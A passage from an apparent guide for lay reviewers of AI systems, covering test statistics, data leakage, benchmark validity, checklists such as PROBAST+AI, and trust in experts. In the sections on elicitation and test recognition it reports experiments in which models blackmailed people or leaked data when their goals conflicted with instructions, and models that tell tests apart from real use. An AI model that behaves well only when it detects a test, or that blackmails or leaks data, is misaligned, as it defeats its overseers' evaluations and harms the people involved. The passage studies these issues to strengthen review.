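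The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real requests. If the company wrote 30 questions and reworded each one ten times, the number of independent attempts may be closer to 30 than to 300, and the bound closer to 10%. People who want harmful instructions also do not pick their wording at random, because once somebody finds a phrasing that works, others will copy it.

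### Failure rates too low to test

The rule of three also shows why nobody can demonstrate very low failure rates by testing alone. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, worked this out for driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

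That calculation assumes a perfect record. After $x$ deaths, the margin of error on the death rate is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ as a share of the rate itself. To get it down to 20%, the company would have to observe

$$x = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 96$$

deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would need even longer, because there would be fewer deaths to count.

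Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has almost covered the shorter distance, with a latest total of 271 million miles (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). The evidence on injuries is already strong. In Waymo's (2026) analysis of the first 220 million of those miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Its figures imply about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had 50. The company does not give a separate comparison for deaths, which would still be too rare to support much of a conclusion on their own. It also collected most of this evidence after the cars entered service, so a regulator who has to decide beforehand could not use it.

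Some safety researchers think Kalra and Paddock framed the problem too harshly. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list, a researcher describes reworking the problem with colleagues. Because nobody would build a car without first taking many precautions, they asked how much safe driving adds to the confidence people already had in it. This is more realistic, but the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the earlier confidence. A reviewer without a technical background has to get much of that confidence from the developer's own file.

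Software that controls aircraft or nuclear plants has to meet much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. Butler and Finelli also checked whether engineers could fix faults as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. For one program, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

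They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. The scan tool qualifies because a computer can process years of old scans in a short time. Getting the correct answers for those scans is harder. To show that the tool misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 bleeds, the company would need to test it on 3,000 bleeds without a miss. At the rate the hospital sees bleeds, that would take about 150,000 scans, and a radiologist would have to confirm which ones showed a bleed.

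A developer may offer to add a second model that checks the first. If each misses 8% of bleeds, both will miss only 8% of 8%, or 0.64%, provided that they fail independently. But a faint bleed that one misses is probably hard for the other as well. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to running several separately written programs side by side. The developer should test the two models together and count how many bleeds both miss.

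If a developer claims a failure rate of one in a million after a few thousand trials, the figure must rest partly on something other than the trials. The reviewer should ask what that is, because it may be a good argument about the design or an assumption that nobody has checked.

### Whether the test answers leaked into training

The calculations so far assume that the company's counts are not misleading. Leakage is the most common technical reason they might be. Kapoor and Narayanan define it as a false link between a model's inputs and the right answers, created by how people collected, sampled or prepared the data. The link does not exist in real use, so the test result usually overstates how well the model will perform.

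Kapoor and Narayanan's survey found leakage affecting 294 scientific papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. It includes one review that found leakage or related errors in 39 of 50 radiology papers and another that found them in 16 of 62. The list shows that competent people often make this mistake, but it cannot show how common leakage is in commercial products, because it covers only research papers in fields where someone looked for errors.

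Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. The scan tool's file could contain any of them.

| Type of leakage | How it could happen with the scan tool | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test set | The company measures the tool on its training scans | The number of scans it kept out of training |
| Preparing all the data together | It copies rare bleeds to balance the data, then splits the scans, so copies land on both sides | The order of the steps |
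| Selecting inputs on all the data | It keeps the image measurements that work best on every scan, including the test scans | The data it used to choose them |
| Duplicates | One scan arrives from two archives under different names | The result of a search for duplicates |
| Inputs the model should not have | The file contains an "urgent" mark that someone added after seeing the bleed | A list of everything the model receives |
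| Testing on the past | The test scans are older than the training scans | The dates of both sets |
| Related cases on both sides | One patient has a scan in each set | The patient list for each set |
| A test set unlike the cases in the claim | The company leaves out unreadable scans | Every exclusion and the reason for it |

Testing on the past is most a problem for models that predict future events. The scan tool does not do this, but testing it on old scans would still reveal little about how it works with new scanners. Some of the other types are easy to recognise once described. One study that Kapoor and Narayanan cite predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Another, on diagnosing autism, left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest.

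Recognising leakage in a finished report is much harder. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies, published in top political science journals, in which complex machine learning models seemed to predict civil wars far better than an older statistical method. Once they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantially better than the older method. Princeton University says that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers.

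Kapoor and Narayanan propose an information sheet of 21 questions in which researchers must argue, for each type of leakage, that their model does not have it. They report that the sheet would have exposed the leakage in each of the civil war studies. A hospital can ask the scan company to fill one in. The answers may be wrong, so a specialist still needs the data and code to check them. But if the company cannot say how it split its data, the hospital has a reason to stop before that check.

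### Who chose the test, and when

A developer can also spoil a test by using it too often. Suppose the scan company trained 20 versions of the tool, each of which would catch 88% of bleeds in the long run. If their errors were unrelated, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one version would catch 92 or more of the 100 test bleeds. The company could put that version in the file and honestly report 92%. Real versions tend to miss the same bleeds, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still make the tool look better than it is.

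The same thing happens if the company moves the threshold after seeing the test results. The reviewer should ask who chose the test scans, how many versions the company tried on them, and on what date it fixed the threshold. The best answer is a plan written before the test. If the company used the test set to choose anything, it needs fresh scans for the final measurement.

Even a clean test may use data that differs from the data at the hospital where the system will be used. Kapoor and Narayanan cite models for detecting pneumonia that were trained on one hospital's images and did worse on another's, because the two hospitals produced their images slightly differently. A radiologist comparing the images by eye might not see the difference.

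The hospital's test on its own past scans deals with much of this at once if the threshold stays fixed, but it needs to be large enough. If the hospital used all 200 bleeds from 10,000 scans and the tool caught 184, the interval would run from about 87% to 95%. With only 20 bleeds, even a perfect result would leave a miss rate of up to 14% plausible. (External validations of real medical devices follow similar logic.)

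### What the developer compared the result with

The hospital can't tell from a sensitivity of 92% whether patients will be better off. The radiologist still reads every scan, so the useful comparison is between waiting times with and without the tool. If emergency doctors already call the radiologist about patients who look seriously ill, the tool may add little for those patients, however accurate it is.

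A fair comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers requires a carefully chosen human crash rate. Waymo puts that rate at 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix, so a company could more than triple its benchmark by using San Francisco's rate instead of Phoenix's. Waymo uses local rates and adjusts them for the districts where its cars drive. Because people do not report every crash to the police, it also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from the records. By a rough calculation, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% without that adjustment, instead of 82%.

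Both figures would be good news, and Waymo publicly explains its choices and admits that no comparison is perfect. Its benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is right for measuring the effect on today's roads but makes the benchmark easier to beat than one based on sober, attentive drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) offers some reassurance, reporting an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The two percentages differ, but both show a large reduction, which a reviewer can trust more than either exact number.

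### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

Developers test general-purpose models largely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Benchmarks tend to have broad names, such as "reasoning" or "safety". Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the named quality. The scan tool has few problems with construct validity because it is tested on its actual job, finding bleeds on scans. A chatbot that passes a medical exam has shown that it can answer exam questions, but not that it can draft a safe discharge letter.

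In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 specialists review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. About 53% included evidence that they measured what they were meant to. Most defined their subject, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

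Bean and colleagues explain how such weaknesses can mislead. One maths exam that benchmark designers reuse does not allow calculators, so its questions use easy numbers, and a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger ones. They consider GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, generally valid for school maths but want more care when people use it as evidence of logical reasoning. Models also did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because the original ones had leaked into their training data. When models learn from huge amounts of text, such leakage can happen even if the developer acts in good faith.

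The review covers papers from 2018 to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which may be the ones in a developer's file. When two specialists assessed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. Lay reviewers can still apply the review's main lesson, which is to ask for ten sample questions from each benchmark and compare them with the claim. If a company says its model is "safe for patients" and all ten questions are multiple-choice items about drug names, a reviewer can see without statistics that the questions don't test that claim.

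### Abilities that the testers did not draw out

Drawing out what a model can do is called elicitation. A developer has every reason to do this well when showing off a model's abilities, but a low score is welcome if the aim is to show that the model cannot do something dangerous. Careless testing can produce that low score through weak elicitation, which makes the model look safer than it is.

Test results depend heavily on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 2% of the time, a tester who tries once will probably see a failure, while one who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing at least one success. Bean and colleagues describe an evaluation in which researchers repeated the trials and found that the model could do the tasks but was unlikely to succeed on any one attempt, which might not stop an attacker with time to keep trying.

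Formatting requirements can also distort test results. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required answers in a structured format, which some models have trouble producing. A model that fails for this reason looks less able than it is, and on a test for dangerous abilities, that failure would look like evidence of safety.

A non-specialist can ask how many attempts the testers made, how long they spent, and whether the model had the software tools that real users will give it. A specialist has to judge whether the effort was good enough. Deeper access helps testers bring out a model's abilities, as Seth and Sankarapu point out using stress tests that involved the AI company OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. A finding that a model lacks an ability can also quickly become outdated. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that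 some of the abilities DeepMind hoped its model lacked are useful in a product, so the company will be working to add them.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because something in the request suggests a test, which Bengio and colleagues reported as a growing problem. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several leading developers resorted to blackmail or leaked data when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and in which models told test settings apart from real use.

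The rule of three gives a sense of the damage. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of test requests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other requests reveal anything about its behaviour in real use, so the bound after $n$ clean attempts becomes

$$\frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

If the model recognises 90% of the 300 attempts as tests, only the other 30 count, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 10%. If it recognises all of them, the results give no bound. The results don't show how many attempts the model recognised. A developer may estimate this by checking how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test, but a model could recognise one without writing that down. This is one reason behavioural tests cannot support some claims of absence.

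### Which problems are visible in a report

| Problem | What a non-specialist can see in the report | What it takes to settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Whether the developer explains how it split the data, but seldom the leak itself | A specialist with the data records, or fresh data |
| Version or threshold chosen after the test | Missing dates, or several versions tried on one test set | Dated records, or a new test |
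| Test unlike real use | Exclusions, test sites and equipment | A test on local data |
| Unfair comparison | Whom or what the developer compared the system with | People who know how the work is done now |
| Low construct validity | A gap between the benchmark's name and its sample questions | A specialist, for the less obvious gaps |
| Weak elicitation | The number of attempts, the time spent and the tools allowed | People who have run similar tests |
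| Test recognition | Only whether the developer looked for it | Close study of the model, and even that may not be enough |

A reviewer can send a report back because it lacks dates or sample questions, even without knowing whether the result is wrong. For the last two rows, even a complete report can mislead the reviewer.

A hospital can at least avoid making its own tests easy for a chatbot to recognise. Before buying one to draft discharge letters, staff could take several hundred real requests from past weeks, remove the patients' names but keep the spelling mistakes, and submit them at the usual pace. Invented patients with tidy histories are more likely to look like a test.

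## Choosing between checklists and expert judgement

The hospital's team now has dozens of questions about leakage, excluded scans, thresholds and other issues. It could put them in a checklist for every reviewer to work through, or give the file to experienced people and rely on expert judgement, meaning assessments that do not follow from a fixed rule. A checklist stops reviewers forgetting questions, while an expert may notice a problem that nobody thought to list. Both methods have a weaker record than their supporters tend to assume.

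### Three instruments called checklists

With a reporting list, the reviewer checks whether the developer has stated something. In medicine the main one for prediction models is TRIPOD+AI. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, describe its aim as complete, accurate and transparent reporting, which makes a study easier to appraise later. With an appraisal list, the reviewer judges whether the developer's methods were sound. A pass list adds a threshold that the system must meet, such as the hospital's limit of 10% false alarms. (EASA's graded list of objectives for aircraft systems is closer to a pass list.)

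The three can give different results for the same item, such as the scan company's note that it split its data by scan.

| Instrument | Question about the test data | Answer from the file |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting list | Does the company state how it separated training scans from test scans? | Yes |
| Appraisal list | Is there evidence that the split prevented leakage? | No, since one patient's scans could be on both sides |
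| Pass list | Is the number of patients in both sets zero? | Nobody can tell without the patient lists |

Splitting scans at random without keeping each patient's scans together could be a serious fault. If the company put one scan in ten into the test set this way, then for any test scan from a patient with two scans, there is a 90% chance that the other scan is in the training data. The company can describe this flawed test accurately and still satisfy every item on a reporting checklist.

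A sound study can also do badly on an appraisal checklist because its report omits information. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* gives this as a reason for not using the newest appraisal tool in full. Many of the studies under review were older than the tool and did not mention safeguards against leakage, so the reviewers expected the ratings to reflect missing information more than proven bias. Unlike those reviewers, a hospital can go through the reporting checklist first and send the file back for missing answers before starting the appraisal.

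### Experiments on reading software documents

Nobody seems to have tested whether a checklist helps lay reviewers find more faults in a machine learning file. The closest evidence comes from experiments on software requirements documents, which describe what a program must do.

In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) recruited 48 computer science graduate students to look for faults in two software requirements documents, one for a water level monitor and the other for a car's cruise control. The students worked in teams of three, reading alone for up to two hours before meeting to combine their findings. The researchers knew of 42 faults in one document and 26 in the other, and had not planted any of them.

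Some teams read with only a general list of fault types to guide them. Others used a checklist of detailed questions taken from industry. In the remaining teams, each member followed a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types. The scenario teams found 51% of the known faults, compared with 35% for the other teams.

In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies and again found that scenarios worked better. But *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) found no evidence of an advantage, and *Are the perspectives really different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) describes two more replications with weak or negative results.

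| Experiment | Readers | Did scenarios find more faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Porter and colleagues, Maryland | 48 students | Yes, 51% against 35% |
| Porter and Votta, Lucent | 18 professionals | Yes, 38% against 21% |
| Lanubile and Visaggio, Bari | 30 people at a university | No |
| Strathclyde | 50 people at a university | On the cruise control document only |
| Linköping | 24 people at a university | No |

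A meta-analysis that Regnell and colleagues cite could not reconcile these results. It offered two possible explanations, but the data could not confirm either. The American readers knew the documents' formal notation better, and they were more likely to have driven a car with cruise control. If the second explanation is right, knowing how people use a product may matter as much as the reading method, which would favour having a radiologist on the hospital's team.

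The experiments agree more about ordinary checklists. In the Maryland, Bari and Lucent experiments, readers using checklists did no better than unaided readers. At Lucent, checklist readers found about 16% of the faults and unaided readers 26%, though each figure comes from only four inspections. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) later compared the two methods on program code. Unaided readers found 43% of the defects and checklist readers 35%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

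Porter and Votta blame the questions, which they consider too general, and the lack of a strategy for answering them. One of their examples is "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" A hospital's checklist could easily have the same weakness. A reviewer who reads "Is the test set independent?" might just look for the word "independent" in the file. A scenario would have the reviewer get the patient list for each set, search for patient numbers that appear in both, and record how many there are.

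A reviewer's focus may matter more than whether the instructions come as a checklist or a scenario. In *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, Lanubile compared scenarios with checklists that each covered one point of view. The 43 graduate students did about equally well with either and preferred the checklists. A hospital could try giving each reviewer a short list on one subject, although Regnell and colleagues had 30 students read as users, designers or testers and found no significant difference between the defects detected in each role.

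Regnell and colleagues also summarise an experiment with 66 people in which reading from an assigned point of view significantly helped those with low or medium experience, but not those with high experience. This is encouraging for non-specialists, although the method lowered productivity.

These readers all had some training in computing, and the faults were in the material they were given. But a scan tool's most serious fault may be in a patient list that the company did not send. The evidence is also old. *Less is More* (2022) notes that there are fewer studies of checklists in modern code review, though one semi-controlled experiment with students found that checklists helped.

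In the Lucent experiment, the professionals' meetings found 5.0% of the known faults for the first time but lost 6.7% that a member had already found. Perhaps colleagues talked the finders out of reporting them, or the finders could no longer reconstruct the problems. The hospital's lead reviewer should collect everyone's written doubts before the meeting and keep each one on the list until somebody answers it in writing.

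### How far reviewers agree when they use PROBAST

PROBAST is a checklist for appraising medical prediction models, including models that detect a disease. The original 2019 version has 20 questions in four areas: the participants, the predictors (the model's inputs), the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers answer each question on a scale from "yes" to "no", or with "no information". They then rate the risk of bias (systematic error in the reported performance) as low, high or unclear for each area and for the study as a whole.

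If the list worked like a ruler, two reviewers would give the same study the same rating. To measure how often they do, researchers correct for agreement by luck:

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of ratings on which reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two reviewers agree on 80% of files when chance would give 60%, the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The common versions, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, estimate $p_e$ differently, so their scores are not directly comparable.

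Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, had six raters assess 42 studies of models that predict skin cancer. The raters were epidemiologists, dermatologists and public health experts, none of whom had used PROBAST before. They rated the first 20 studies with only the published instructions. Before rating the other 22, they had training sessions, spent two four-hour meetings settling their disagreements, and received a manual with decision rules for melanoma studies.

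| Rating | AC1 before training | AC1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Analysis | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Overall risk of bias | 0.07 | 0.48 |

Before the training, the overall ratings agreed little more than they would have by chance. Agreement was highest on the outcome, where melanoma has an established definition, and low on the analysis, which takes more statistical knowledge and judgement. Training helped with both, but six educated people with a manual still often disagreed about the analysis. A hospital's own reviewers will probably have the most trouble with the analysis too.

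The experiment had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Kaiser and colleagues also warn that two groups can learn different standards even when the members of each group agree equally well with one another. Nobody had a set of correct ratings to check either group's standard against.

Other results vary. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias*, which drew on 139 systematic reviews, also reported low agreement. But in *Risk prediction models for cognitive impairment*, two reviewers who rated 19 studies reached a kappa of 0.78, which indicates good agreement. Some teams now work hard to achieve this. For *A systematic review of machine learning-based prognostic models for acute pancreatitis*, the researchers held weekly training meetings for six months. A clinician and a data scientist assessed each model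 separately, and a third person settled their disagreements.

### What PROBAST+AI added

The 2019 questions did not work well for some machine learning methods. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with 34 questions, 16 about building the model and 18 about testing it. This separation is useful because a good test can reliably show that a badly built model performs poorly, but reviewers learn little from a bad test, even if the model is well built.

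One of the new questions is whether there is evidence that the developer avoided leakage when splitting the data. Based on the scan company's note, a reviewer would answer "no" or "no information". Fairness to different groups of patients also gets more attention throughout. Moons and colleagues name regulators as intended users, along with healthcare professionals who want to check a model before buying it.

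Three rounds of surveys, each with 95 to 144 respondents, and a 26-person meeting shaped the final list. That is good evidence that specialists consider the questions important, but it doesn't show that people who use the list reject more bad models. The agreement scores above come from studies that used the older version, so they may not hold for this one.

Under the PROBAST+AI guidance, a single "no" does not automatically put an area at high risk. Reviewers must ask whether a developer who corrected for the rarity of a disease tested the model on data without that correction. For the scan tool, a strict reader might answer "no", because bleeds are more common in the company's test set than at the hospital. The sensitivity figure could still be right, so someone has to judge how much the "no" matters for that claim.

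Some reviewers remove that judgement. In *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, any "no" or "probably no" put the whole area at high risk, which turned an appraisal list into a pass list. The rule is simple and easy to defend, but it punishes small mistakes by the reviewer. If a reviewer wrongly answers "no" to 5% of questions, and the mistakes are independent, a flawless study has a

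$$1 - 0.95^{18} \approx 60\%$$

chance of a high-risk rating somewhere among the 18 questions about testing. The longer the list, the worse this problem gets.

Reviewers have begun to use language models to fill in checklists. For *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, ChatGPT helped to find the relevant passages and made preliminary PROBAST+AI judgements. Two researchers checked every assessment, and people made the final decisions. This shows how a team can divide the work, but it did not test whether ChatGPT's answers were right. A reviewer who sees a draft "yes" may look less hard for reasons to answer "no", so it would be safer to answer the questions first and then compare the answers with the model's.

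### The wider case for rules, and its limits

Psychologists have compared rules with expert judgement since the 1950s. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies in which both a person and a formula predicted something about people's health or behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in a third to almost half of the studies, and the experts did in 6% to 16%. The two were about equal in the rest.

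This is strong evidence for letting a rule combine information when people have enough past cases to build the rule and can check whether it was right. Reviews of machine learning systems rarely meet these conditions. No hospital has a thousand old files with a record of which tools later harmed patients, so nobody can calculate how heavily a missing patient list should count. A checklist also tells reviewers what to look at but not how to weigh the answers, as a formula would. Applying the same limit to every case is still useful in these reviews. The hospital set its 10% limit before seeing the results, and an expert who argues afterwards that 12% would be fine should need a very good reason.

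The usual example of a successful checklist comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reports that after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a 19-item list, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications from 11% to 7%. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014), which covers 101 hospitals, reports that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could easily have been due to chance, and that complications barely changed.

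Both studies compared patients before and after hospitals began using the checklist, so other changes may have affected the results. Ontario's hospitals also started with much lower death rates, which left less room for improvement, and the data do not rule out a modest benefit. Still, a checklist may help more when a committed team introduces it with training than when a whole province requires it, since people can tick a box without doing the step it stands for.

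The surgical checklist is only partly comparable to AI review, because it mostly reminds people to do things they already know how to do, such as confirming the patient's identity. A reminder to check for leakage is little help to someone who doesn't know how. Reminders would work better for simple review steps, such as confirming that the test report covers the version on sale.

### Experts disagree too

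Like checklists, the judgement of experienced specialists can be unreliable. Two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, show how much a decision can depend on which specialists review a paper.

In 2014 the organisers of the NeurIPS machine learning conference sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. After adjusting for generous and harsh markers, they estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

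In 2021 a new team of organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, analysed 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%. Had each committee accepted papers at random at the same average rate, $a = 0.227$, they would have disagreed on

$$2a(1-a) \approx 35\%$$

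of them. The committees did better than that, but about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two still reached opposite decisions. A hospital that hires one panel of experts and hears no dissent could be in the same position without knowing it.

Some of the disagreement was mild. If borderline decisions count as agreement, the share of conflicting decisions falls to 16%. Conference reviewers also judge whether a paper is new and interesting, and they accept only about a quarter of submissions. Specialists should agree far more often about whether two data sets share patients, but they might not agree much more often about, for example, whether a company tried hard enough to draw out a chatbot's dangerous abilities.

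Reviewers could also flag papers for a separate ethics review. Reviewers of one set of copies flagged 23 papers and reviewers of the other set flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Beygelzimer and colleagues connect this to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag. The small overlap is the best argument in either experiment for writing down in advance when a reviewer must ask a specialist for help.

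Cortes and Lawrence also found that reviewers' scores correlated with later citations for rejected papers but not for accepted ones. Citations are a poor measure of quality, but the result suggests that reviewers are better at recognising weak work than at ranking good work. An expert's specific objection may therefore deserve more weight than general approval.

### A working rule

A question belongs on the fixed list if it applies to every file of its type and two careful people with the same documents should give the same answer. "How many scans did the company exclude, and how many of those showed a bleed?" meets this test. "How many times did the testers try each harmful request?" also meets it for a chatbot. Each question should come with instructions for finding the answer, as in the scenarios that worked in Maryland and at Lucent. The list should also be short enough that reviewers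 don't start ticking boxes just to finish it.

Reviewers need judgement to decide how much a checklist answer matters. No checklist can settle whether the excluded scans resemble the ones this hospital produces at night, or whether a six-minute delay is acceptable for a particular bleed. The reviewer should write down the reason for each judgement so that a colleague can disagree with it.

The team should agree on its escalation triggers, the answers that oblige a reviewer to take a question to someone else, before it opens the file. These five would cover most cases:

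- The company has not answered a question, even after a reminder.
- The answer points to a fault that could make the main result worthless.
- The answer is favourable and important, but nobody on the team can check it.
- Two reviewers who worked separately gave different answers.
- Someone has noticed a problem that the list does not cover.

The third trigger is easy to overlook because a good answer rarely worries anyone. It has a precedent in medical research, where Langenhuijsen and colleagues tested a short form of PROBAST and recommend following it with the full version when a study's rating is low or unclear risk. The full version is unnecessary when a study already looks bad, but it may find problems that the short form missed in a study that looks good.

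When there is a trigger, somebody must find an answer, but the trigger alone is not grounds for rejecting the tool. The rule applies to five items from the scan tool's file as follows.

| Item in the file | Fixed question and answer | Left to judgement | Escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company split the data by scan | Do the sets share any patients? Unknown | Nothing until the lists arrive | Yes, to a machine learning specialist, with the patient lists |
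| It left out ten unreadable scans with bleeds | Does the claim cover such scans? Yes | Whether the scans were truly unreadable | Yes, to the company for the result with all ten included, then to the radiologist |
| It reports 90 false alarms in 900 scans | Is the whole 95% interval at or below 10%? No, it runs from 8% to 12% | Nothing | No, the evidence fails this limit and the company needs more scans |
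| The tool found 8 of 12 bleeds in patients with earlier surgery | Are there enough cases to judge this group? No | Whether to exclude these patients for now | Yes, to the statistician and the radiologist |
| It tested on approved makes of scanner | Has the hospital changed its image software since? Yes, last spring | How much the images now differ | Yes, to the imaging manager, who arranges a test on recent scans |

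Only the first item needs a machine learning specialist. The third needs no expert, and the lead reviewer should be wary if someone offers an expert to explain the result away. The last is on the list only because somebody at this hospital knew about the new software. After each review, the team should add any problem that someone caught but that wasn't on the list, and remove questions that have never affected a decision, unless the fault they are meant to detect would be disastrous.

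## Relying on specialists, explanations and AI assistants

The hospital's working rule is to send the company's patient lists to a machine learning specialist. Suppose the specialist finds that 14 of the test patients with bleeds were also in the training data but says the overlap is too small to matter, while another specialist thinks it ruins the test. The lead reviewer has to act on one of these opinions but does not know enough machine learning to repeat either analysis.

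### Goldman's problem of the novice and two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how anyone in this position can make a justified choice. He points out that scientists can judge a colleague partly by comparing the colleague's answers with their own, but a novice has no answers to compare. He calls statements that the novice can check "exoteric" and the rest "esoteric". Goldman disagrees with the philosopher John Hardwig, who had described a layperson's trust in an expert as necessarily blind. He argues that a novice who cannot share an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking those reasons are good, and he looks for these grounds in five kinds of evidence.

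Specialists' arguments can help even a novice who cannot follow them. If one specialist answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against reading much into quick, smooth answers, because coaching can produce them. A specialist who has spent years presenting products to customers may well sound better than one who has spent years checking data, so the hospital should ask for the exchange in writing.

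Agreement from other experts counts only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Let $H$ be the claim that the test is sound, and let $X$ and $Y$ mean that two specialists believe it. Their agreement supports the claim by a factor of

$$\frac{P(X \wedge Y \mid H)}{P(X \wedge Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

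Suppose each specialist is three times as likely to approve a sound test as a leaky one. Starting from even odds, one approval makes it 75% likely that the test is sound, and a second, independent approval makes it 90%. But if the second specialist goes along with the first 80% of the time whether or not the test is sound, the second approval adds no evidence and the figure stays at 75%. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle does not hold in general and that his formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The hospital can avoid most of this dispute by asking what each specialist examined. Someone who went through the patient lists adds more than someone who read a colleague's memo about them. Machine learning specialists may also have learned the same habits from the same papers, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

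Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts, since other experts award them. Credentials are a rough guide in a field where the qualifications are so new. A doctorate in language models is little evidence that someone can trace patients through hospital records. Lay judges may also give credentials too much weight. *The Message or the Messenger* cites research in which people favoured experts with long experience or degrees from prestigious universities.

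Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Payment and career ties matter for AI specialists too, but so many have worked for developers that comparing these ties may not help a reviewer choose between the two candidates. Goldman also worries about biases that a whole field shares, such as a tendency to exaggerate evidence to outsiders to attract funding. A medical statistician with no stake in machine learning could be a useful check on such biases.

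Goldman thinks a specialist's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. In 2001 only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. A novice can therefore check a specialist's old predictions once the outcomes are obvious. In machine learning, a novice can check a specialist's opinion that a leak was harmless once somebody tests the system on new patients. But hardly anyone keeps such records for individual reviewers, and Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally get them. He calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

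### What happens when judges assess science

American judges have faced a similar problem since 1993, when the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision made them responsible for keeping unreliable science out of trials. The Court suggested factors to consider, including whether a theory is falsifiable (meaning some possible observation would prove it wrong), how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it.

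Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, interviewed a nationally representative, stratified random sample of 400 state judges by telephone, using structured questions about how they would apply the court's criteria. Only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. Few asked the interviewer to define either term, although most supported their role as gatekeepers. Reviewers who don't know that they have misunderstood a term will not ask a specialist about it.

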